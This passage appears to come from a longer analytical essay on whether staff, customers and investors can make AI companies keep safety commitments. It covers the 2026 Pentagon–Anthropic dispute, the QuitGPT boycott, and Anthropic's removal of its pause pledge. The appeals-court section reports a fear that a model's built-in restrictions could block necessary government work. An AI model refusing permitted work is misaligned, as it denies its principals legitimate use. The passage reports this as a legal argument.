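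Some investors argue for a public listing instead. Intelligize reports that Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter invested in OpenAI, has said AI developers need the transparency that the law requires of public companies. A listed company must tell shareholders about major risks, and they can sue if it misleads them and the share price falls when the truth comes out. Even an investor who doesn't care about safety might then sue over a false statement about a safety test. But the rules protect investors from deception. If the company openly announces that it is weakening a safety commitment and its shares rise, shareholders have no loss to sue over.

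Investors who have funded OpenAI since its restructuring have shown little sign of asking for more caution. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December 2025, days before the deadline, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). In the next round, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, with $35 billion of it conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports. An investor could similarly withhold money until an outside auditor confirms that a company has run the safety tests it promised, but the reported terms of these deals include no such condition.

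## Limits on military use: staff petitions and customer boycotts, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Google's employees got the company to give up a military contract and publish limits on how it would use AI. Google deleted its limits on weapons and surveillance in 2025. In 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept any lawful military use. Staff at Google and OpenAI protested, but both companies signed contracts. Customers joined only this last dispute, when many people deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude.

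People need no technical training to understand a promise not to build autonomous weapons or spy on citizens. If employees and customers can enforce any safety commitment, they should be able to enforce this kind.

### Project Maven

Many Google employees learned only in early 2018 that their company was supplying technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. Press reports at the time said that about 4,000 employees signed the letter and about a dozen resigned. The signatories made up roughly 5% of the 85,000 or so employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

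On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published its AI Principles, which ruled out surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity. That October it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some required certifications.

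Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* cites Maven as the precedent for the protests of 2026, but conditions in 2018 were unusually favourable to the protesters. Google had told staff the contract was worth only about $9 million, although leaked emails suggested managers hoped for much more later. The employees had one named project to oppose, and Google could satisfy them by letting the contract expire. The government didn't threaten to punish Google for leaving.

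Google's staff were also asking for a new commitment rather than enforcing an old one. Their success shows that employees can get a company to write down a limit, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can make the company keep it.

### The pledge Google deleted

On 4 February 2025 Google revised its commitments, rather than breaching them, by removing the section on applications it would not pursue. It replaced the bans on weapons and surveillance with a promise to weigh benefits against harms and to respect international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement.

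Some employees complained internally, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023, said he was "very disappointed". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly because Google had deleted the pledge. But no petition as large as the one in 2018 followed, and Google did not restore the text.

The deletion gave employees less to organise around than Maven had. With Maven, they could ask Google to drop one contract, but in 2025 nobody could identify a weapon that the deleted text would have prevented.

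Protest had also become riskier. In April 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Moving to a competitor had become less attractive, since OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. Both changes raised the belief threshold, the first by increasing p and the second by worsening the outside option, so employees needed more confidence that others would join them.

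### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Нейросеть попала под отмену* that by early 2026 Anthropic was the only company supplying AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

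The Pentagon wanted to remove both limits. In a memo of 9 January, it had given its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms that allowed any lawful use. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarises the Pentagon's position as a refusal to let private vendors dictate how it used technology it had bought. The difference between these terms and Anthropic's limits mattered because some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent may be legal. For example, US agencies can buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers, and AI makes it much easier to build profiles of individuals from it.

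Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of Friday 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, which would shut it out of defence work. Anthropic refused on Thursday. On Friday President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

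### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was under this pressure, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers verified that signatories worked at the companies but let them remain publicly anonymous.

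Axios's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* gives the Thursday evening count and puts Alphabet's workforce at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000. The later count comes from *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The percentages use the upper limits of these workforce figures, so the true shares are slightly higher for Google and may be much higher for OpenAI.

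| | Google signatories | OpenAI signatories | Share of Alphabet staff | Share of OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2026 | Over 160 | Over 40 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 28 February 2026 | 573 | 93 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The letter had 957 signatures by 4 March, according to Kim (2026), in *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*. It drew a much smaller share of Google's staff than the Maven petition had. The drop was even larger at OpenAI, where 97% of staff had signed a letter in November 2023. Alphabet's figure understates support among the people who build its models, because most of its employees don't work on AI, but that explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI.

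The signatories understood their problem much as Weingast did. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" and added that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They wanted the letter to create "shared understanding" (quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*), and hoped this common knowledge would keep the Pentagon from dividing the companies.

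That depends on how much each company gained by signing alone. In an example with invented numbers, two companies each get 3 points if both refuse the Pentagon's terms, and a company that refuses alone loses 1 point. The table shows one company's payoffs.

| | The other refuses | The other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3 | −1 |
| Sign a small contract | 2 | 1 |
| Sign a large contract | 5 | 3 |

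With a small contract, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so it will refuse if it learns that the other will. If the contract is large, each does best by signing regardless of what the other does, and shared understanding won't change that. Staff could change it by making the contract less valuable. If resignations would take 3 points from a company that signed, the large contract would be worth only 2 or 0, and both companies could again settle on refusing.

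The signatories had told their leaders what they wanted and shown each other that they were not alone. But they had not threatened to quit, so a company that ignored them could expect to keep nearly all of its researchers.

Unions and other organisations representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also published a similar appeal on 27 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Kim reports that 199 founders, engineers and investors asked the government to withdraw the designation. That is a rare case of investors publicly defending a company's limit, though they may have cared more about the government's power to blacklist a business than about surveillance.

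### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day after Anthropic refused. Sam Altman had told employees that the deal would include the same limits Anthropic wanted, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. If it did, OpenAI kept the limits, but its deal still made it much easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic.

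The terms of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon are disputed. Kommersant reports that OpenAI agreed to "any lawful purpose", though the contract could still contain narrower restrictions elsewhere. Kim reports that OpenAI added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance after critics objected that the Pentagon could use the technology to spy on civilians. According to BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026), the company said the ban covered using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" to watch US citizens, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* nonetheless describes the new safeguards as full of obvious loopholes.

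The protests therefore seem to have won a change in the wording. Staff and customers were protesting during the same few days, so their influence can't be separated. Fortune (2026) reported that at least one senior employee left over the deal, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work.

Two months later, in late April, the press reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had just asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

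Google had not dropped every limit. In February it had withdrawn from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg, although it officially cited a lack of resources. But the company can block a project on ethical grounds only if it knows what the project is for, and the April agreement does not require the Pentagon to explain each use.

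By then Google's 2018 principles were no longer in force, so its staff had no written company commitment to defend. Under those principles, they could have argued that an agreement without a binding limit on autonomous weapons risked a breach. Instead they used the limits of a rival, Anthropic, as their focal point and asked Google to adopt them.

### An attempt to rally senior colleagues

In August 2026 a research scientist who had resigned from Google DeepMind over the agreement published an account of how he had tried to prevent it. He had concluded that losing 100 ordinary research engineers would not trouble Google much, but that the company might give way to a few people it couldn't replace. He focused on one of these, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist and a leader of Google's Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal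 autonomous weapons.

The scientist and some friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and found several senior employees who signalled they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. The scientist also drafted a 25-page proposal for limits the company could offer the Pentagon and for a review body to oversee them. He sent it to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. By the scientist's account, they never gave him an assessment.

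He relied on one person because he thought Google could break up a coalition. If several senior people threatened to leave, the company could offer some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million each, and the others would lose confidence. A simple calculation supports him. If each person has an 80% chance of holding firm, independently of the others, and the threat works only if everyone does, it works 80% of the time with one person, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

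But a coalition is less fragile when it has more members than it needs. If ten people make the threat and any five are enough to make it credible, it works more than 99% of the time under the same assumption. This is why a list like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, with far more names than it needed, is so hard to break. The weak point is the assumption that people decide independently, since those who see a colleague take the bonus may follow.

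Dean publicly supported Anthropic by signing a court brief, in a personal capacity, with other employees of Google and OpenAI. Fortune called it an unusual show of solidarity between rivals. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the brief had made some officials more hesitant to rely on Google, partly because they remembered the protest over Maven. So an old protest and a handful of signatures could still make a customer doubt that Google would keep working with it.

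It wasn't enough to prevent the deal. The scientist thinks a threat to resign would have produced at least some binding terms, so he infers that Dean never made one. This is a guess, since Dean may have objected strongly in private and failed, or decided that Google should sign. The scientist warns readers that they can't check his descriptions of private conversations, and he has an obvious interest in showing that others could have done more.

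Parts of his account still help explain why people waited. Senior managers repeatedly told him that Google would not accept such terms, which gave anyone who believed them a reason to do nothing. He learned of the signing late at night through a private message group, and he says Google never announced it to staff. Once the agreement was signed, protesters could no longer prevent it and could only ask Google to leave it.

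He also sought help from an international association for safe and ethical AI. Its leaders announced at their conference that they would poll members on supporting Anthropic, but he writes that they never did. A lopsided result would have shown researchers at several companies how many of their peers agreed with them. He knows of only one other person who resigned over Google's agreement.

### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

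Customers reacted faster than staff and in much larger numbers. Organisers of the QuitGPT campaign claimed more than 4 million participants, according to Kommersant. Nobody has verified this figure, and people who join a campaign online do not always cancel anything. Even if all 4 million had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost less than half a percent of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February.

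App data give firmer evidence. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) presents estimates by the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before, and one-star reviews of the app rose by 775%. US downloads of Claude grew by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. On Monday, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

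The effect on ChatGPT's use was much smaller. Its US downloads rose on Friday and fell over the weekend, but Sunday's level was only about 6% below Thursday's. Daily users in the United States were down 2% from the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose on Monday.

Percentages made the movement look larger than it was because Claude's audience was small to begin with. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so if just 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

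Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States on 28 February. It had already been climbing before the dispute peaked, from 124th place on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February. Fortune (2026) cites Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT, as another likely cause. The dispute probably explains the final jump to first place, which takes far more downloads than the earlier gains, but not the whole rise.

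The anger lasted longer than a weekend, and uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at about three times their usual level, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Claude's share of the US market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. ChatGPT's worldwide share fell to 46.4% in May (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026).

But ChatGPT kept growing, with a reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, a third more than in February. It was losing market share because its rivals were growing even faster. A Sensor Tower analyst attributed their growth to better models as well as public sentiment.

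Google's gains are especially hard to read as support for limits on military use. By the end of May, Gemini had 27.7% of the market and Claude had 10.3%, according to The American Bazaar. Google had by then signed an agreement that gave the Pentagon wider freedom than the terms OpenAI had announced. Customers had left OpenAI in a surge over the agreement it signed on the day Anthropic was blacklisted. Google signed quietly two months later, and there was no comparable surge of departures from Gemini, even though QuitGPT also urged people to avoid Google.

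### Why customers acted on this issue

Customers usually have little reason to enforce a technical safety commitment, since they rarely see a breach and may get a stronger model sooner because of it. Anthropic still gained new users in February 2026, the month it removed its pause pledge.

Domestic surveillance was different because American users could imagine themselves as the victims. They didn't need to read a safety framework to know what they were objecting to. They could also compare two companies in the news, one that had refused and lost its contract and another that took its place.

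Leaving was easy as well. Claude had a free version, and Anthropic had recently added a feature that let people import the memories another chatbot had stored about them. In the earlier formulas, c was close to zero and p was zero, since OpenAI can't punish someone for deleting an app. A customer therefore hardly needs to know whether others will join. She can leave on principle, or to feel that she has done something, even if she thinks the boycott will fail.

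Customers can join a boycott without counting on others, which makes it easier to start than a strike but also weaker. They don't have to agree on what they want, and these customers had several complaints. QuitGPT's organisers also attacked OpenAI's political spending and its lobbying against state AI laws. OpenAI could not know which concession, if any, would bring people back. It also lost no subscription revenue when users of the free version left.

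The app-store ranking may have partly made up for the lack of organisation because, like the running count of signatures at OpenAI in 2023, it showed everyone that others were acting. It also visibly rewarded Anthropic for keeping its limit. But Anthropic refused on Thursday, before downloads surged, so customers did not make it refuse, although its managers may have hoped for such a response.

### When the customer can punish everyone else

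Few if any reports describe a large business leaving OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. Large customers ought to be better enforcers than the public, because they are few, spend a lot and can write conditions into contracts. Microsoft did file a court brief supporting Anthropic. But most companies that buy AI care mainly about price, reliability and legal risk, and the government had just made Anthropic the riskier supplier.

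Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude altogether, even in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Until he retreated from this claim, a contractor that agreed with both of Anthropic's limits still had reason to look for another supplier, because it could lose its defence business if it kept using Claude.

Medieval merchant guilds sustained embargoes by expelling members who kept trading with the offender. QuitGPT had no such power over its supporters. The Pentagon had something close to it over its contractors, which made it the customer best able to organise a boycott in this dispute, and it used that ability against the company that had kept its word.

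Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, notes that any customer may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but a government can also use its public powers to damage the supplier's business with others. Two courts, applying different statutes, have reached different conclusions about whether the government lawfully did so in this case.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
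|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic on four of five claims | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Main reasoning | The government was retaliating for protected speech | The Pentagon had grounds to fear that Claude's restrictions would block national-security work |

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her evidence included an internal Pentagon memo that cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level, according to Mondaq. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

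The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with those conclusions but thought the Pentagon's motive did not settle the case under the law before them. They wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use these restrictions to stop Claude from doing necessary work. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still buy Claude under this ruling.

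A safety limit is worth more when the company builds it into the product instead of only writing it down, but on the majority's reasoning, building it in helps to justify treating the company as a risk. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar objection in October, when they asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that no company could keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

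Let L be what a company would lose in staff and customers by giving up a limit on military use, G the value of the government contract it would lose by keeping the limit, and B any further punishment for keeping it. A company that cares only about its own losses keeps the limit when L > G + B. If G is 2 and there is no further punishment, employees and customers need to threaten a loss of more than 2. If the government adds a punishment of 6, they need to threaten more than 8.

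Anthropic kept its limits despite severe punishment, so its managers either expected L to be large or cared about something besides these losses. The government may also find B hard to sustain when it needs the product. The former officials noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. But the Pentagon has since signed agreements with several other AI suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, and an official said it would "never again" rely on just one. Having several suppliers will make it easier for the Pentagon to ignore the next company's refusal.

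Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, given its record in similar cases. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

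## Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, two days before it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic gave up its best-known safety commitment, a promise dating from 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. By its own account, it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and going ahead without adequate safeguards when it made the change.

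### What the policy promised

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework and the first of its kind. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stricter safeguards for more capable models. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk.

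Anthropic advertised this pledge. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to proposals from the British government, the company wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, still contained the pledge. Anthropic wrote that if a model in training reached the level that required ASL-3 security before that security was ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented" it. For existing models, managers could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.

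Version 3.0, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many safeguards for more dangerous models are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, in two situations:

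- Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

The table compares three versions. The last row draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

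| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Pause training, with interim measures for existing models | Delay only in the two situations above |
| Deadline for defining the next level's safeguards | ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reaches ASL-3 | Before training or releasing a model that needs them | No detailed lists for future levels |
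| When rivals' conduct can loosen the rules | Extreme emergency | A rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Most stronger safeguards depend on rivals from the start |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It added a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models that only its staff use. It also added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

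### Who had to agree

The procedure for amending the policy was undemanding and largely internal. From the start, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Trust. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes.

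Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as five people with no financial stake in the company, who choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trustees can therefore influence the policy through those directors, but the amendment clause gives them no veto. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule or alter the Trust itself, though it also criticizes Anthropic for not having published the details.

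Employees and customers have no vote on changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy, but a revision that the board has approved is not a violation. California may also be unable to enforce some of the policy's promises under its law, because Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

### The case for the change

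Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

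An example with invented numbers shows how a pause could increase total risk. Suppose Anthropic's models create 1 point of risk a year and its rivals' models create 4, for a total of 5. If Anthropic pauses, the total first falls to 4. But if the customers and researchers Anthropic loses help rivals move faster, adding 1 point, and the loss of its safety research adds another half point, the total rises to 5.5.

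Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for any company to meet alone. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching capabilities that would require such protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without something like a pause, possibly for years.

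Anthropic had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. A pause based on this evidence might not have persuaded anyone else to act.

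Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A severe penalty is a poor way to enforce a promise if the company that would suffer it also decides whether the test has been met. Williams and Freund conclude that openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping one that Anthropic would not follow.

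### The case against it

Critics reply that if a company can cancel a promise once keeping it might hurt the business, the promise was never binding. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic had not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". On this view, Anthropic was only ever going to pause if its leadership thought pausing was a good idea.

People may have relied on the promise. One commenter claimed that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied to resist the Sirens. Another claimed that people had made career decisions because of it. Someone who appears to be Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but asked who had promised what to whom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and points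 out that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made them.

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he says that a voluntary pause was never his main hope, and that early proposals for such policies included escape clauses in case less careful developers rushed ahead. Anthropic's policy did include one, but Williams and Freund found that in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended it to any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky's account therefore fits the second version better than the first, and readers who relied on the 2023 policy had good reason to expect a firmer commitment.

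The escape clause also makes it unclear why Anthropic needed to rewrite the policy. It could have kept the pledge and used the clause when a rival forced it to, and it would then have had to press the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund object that this option would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk its own models added. But using the clause would have been a public event at a known moment, which employees could have prepared for, and rewriting the policy first ensured that it would never happen.

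Williams and Freund think a pause could also have prompted others to act by showing that Anthropic took the danger seriously. In the example above, the pause raised risk by half a point. It would still be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-eight chance of bringing in regulation that removed 4 points of risk. Karnofsky doubts that a company can count on such an opportunity. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for a call for global action to succeed.

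Another worry is that other companies will copy the new starting point. If two companies each match whatever the other does, then under the old design both start with strong safeguards and keep them as long as the other does, whereas under the new one both start with weaker safeguards and wait for the other to improve. Either outcome can last, so the starting point may determine which one they get. Anthropic has tried to reduce this danger by promising to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar or lower cost.

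At least part of the policy was binding. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes it would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy. These safeguards were a manageable burden, however, and no one has seen whether the policy could have made the company accept a long pause.

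### How employees, investors and customers responded

The public argument was mostly among people who follow AI safety closely. Karnofsky defended the change at length under his own name. Some commenters supported him, and others called the change a broken promise. There is little public sign that Anthropic's employees organised a response, such as a petition or a threat to leave, or that any of them gave the rewrite as their reason for resigning.

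Investors had little reason to resist the change, because the old policy could have stopped the company's most valuable work for years and the new one made that much less likely. One commenter complained that the debate ignored the fortune that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to make from a public listing. That doesn't show that his reasons for the change were insincere, but employees with shares also had a financial interest in believing them.

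Customers' reactions to the removal are nearly impossible to isolate. The surge in Claude downloads later that week followed Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, and many of the new users may never have heard of the pause pledge. The revenue figures Anthropic published that spring don't isolate those reactions either, because the Pentagon dispute, advertising and new products all affected sales. Revenue growth would show that any commercial penalty was too small to outweigh these other influences, but it would not show that customers approved of the removal.

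### Why a revision is hard to resist

In February 2026, Anthropic's board followed the proper procedure to change the rule against training a model without the required security, so an employee who objected had to persuade colleagues that the new policy was worse. If Anthropic had broken the rule instead, employees would have had the clear violation that Weingast's model requires.

The belief threshold can show how much this matters. Suppose an employee thinks a revision is either a harmful retreat or a useful correction. She would gain 10 points by reversing a retreat and lose 5 by reversing a correction. As in earlier examples, she loses 2 points by challenging the revision and another 6 if the challenge fails.

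| Her confidence that the revision is a retreat | Average gain from reversing it | How likely others must be to join |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as with a clear breach | 10 | 50% |
| 80% | 7 | 62% |
| 60% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 40% | 1 | She should not challenge |

An employee who trusts the leadership will give the second possibility more weight. Anthropic's staff had new reason to trust their managers that week, when the managers accepted severe punishment from the Pentagon to keep other limits. An employee with doubts also has less reason to act on them if she expects most colleagues to accept management's explanation.

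Anthropic also made improvements in the same rewrite that removed the pledge. Employees who cared most about pausing lost something, but those who cared most about openness gained the risk reports. Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it, largely because of the reports and the roadmap. Their overall judgment may well be right, but combining a retreat with improvements makes it harder for people to agree on a single demand, even if the company adds the improvements in good faith.

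Smaller revisions had already changed the ASL-3 security standard. The 2023 policy required that even states be unable to steal an ASL-3 model's weights without significant expense. The May 2025 version excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, on the grounds that further tests should confirm that the model would not help them much. A footnote also excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month, so it set these exclusions just as it first had to meet the standard.

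These changes were technical, and few people outside the company would have noticed them. In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of retreating, but acknowledged that it had mostly avoided scandal. The formula suggests why. With the same costs, an employee who would gain only 2 points by reversing a change should never challenge it. Three such changes together take away 6 points, and she should resist a single change of that size if she thinks others are more than 67% likely to join. But the changes come one at a time, and she judges each against the version before it.

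Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, most recently on 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Frequent revision may only mean that the company is correcting mistakes quickly. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which make the smaller changes easier to check. It lists none for version 3.0, perhaps because it rewrote so much of the text, so readers had less help working out the largest change.

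### Consent or inability to coordinate

Anthropic's employees may have stayed quiet because most of them read the reasons for the change and found them convincing, in which case they did not fail to enforce anything. But they would have been just as quiet if many had disagreed and each had believed that nobody else would join them in speaking up.

Some features of the company support the first explanation. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discourages employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Speaking out should therefore be less risky than it was for OpenAI's staff before May 2024, but an objector could still damage her career or the value of her shares.

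An anonymous survey would help to distinguish consent from a failure to coordinate. It should ask employees whether they support the change and what share of their colleagues they think support it. If 80% support it and most people guess about 80%, the employees have consented. If 60% oppose it but most people guess that only 20% do, they have failed to coordinate. Publishing the result would also correct employees' wrong guesses about their colleagues, so a company confident of its staff's support has a good reason to run one.

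Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object while the old text was still in force. If it had published a draft two months earlier and invited staff to comment anonymously, a lack of opposition would be better evidence of consent. Former employees' opinions could also help, especially those of people who have sold their shares. If they objected far more often than current staff with similar jobs, the risk of speaking out probably kept some current staff quiet, although people who leave may have been more critical already.

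Employees' later behaviour could be a further test. If they accepted the rewrite because competitors would not stop, they should insist on a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't show that its model is safe. Version 3.0 still promises a delay then, but Anthropic decides whether it has a lead, and its employees may disagree about that too.

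## Staff organising in 2026 and the OpenAI dismissals

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development. By early October it had 1,386 signatures. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, put the number from OpenAI at 394, about four times as many as had signed the letter on military use by the end of February. But when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October, including the one who coined the term "pacing", their colleagues did not protest publicly.

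### A petition that chief executives could sign

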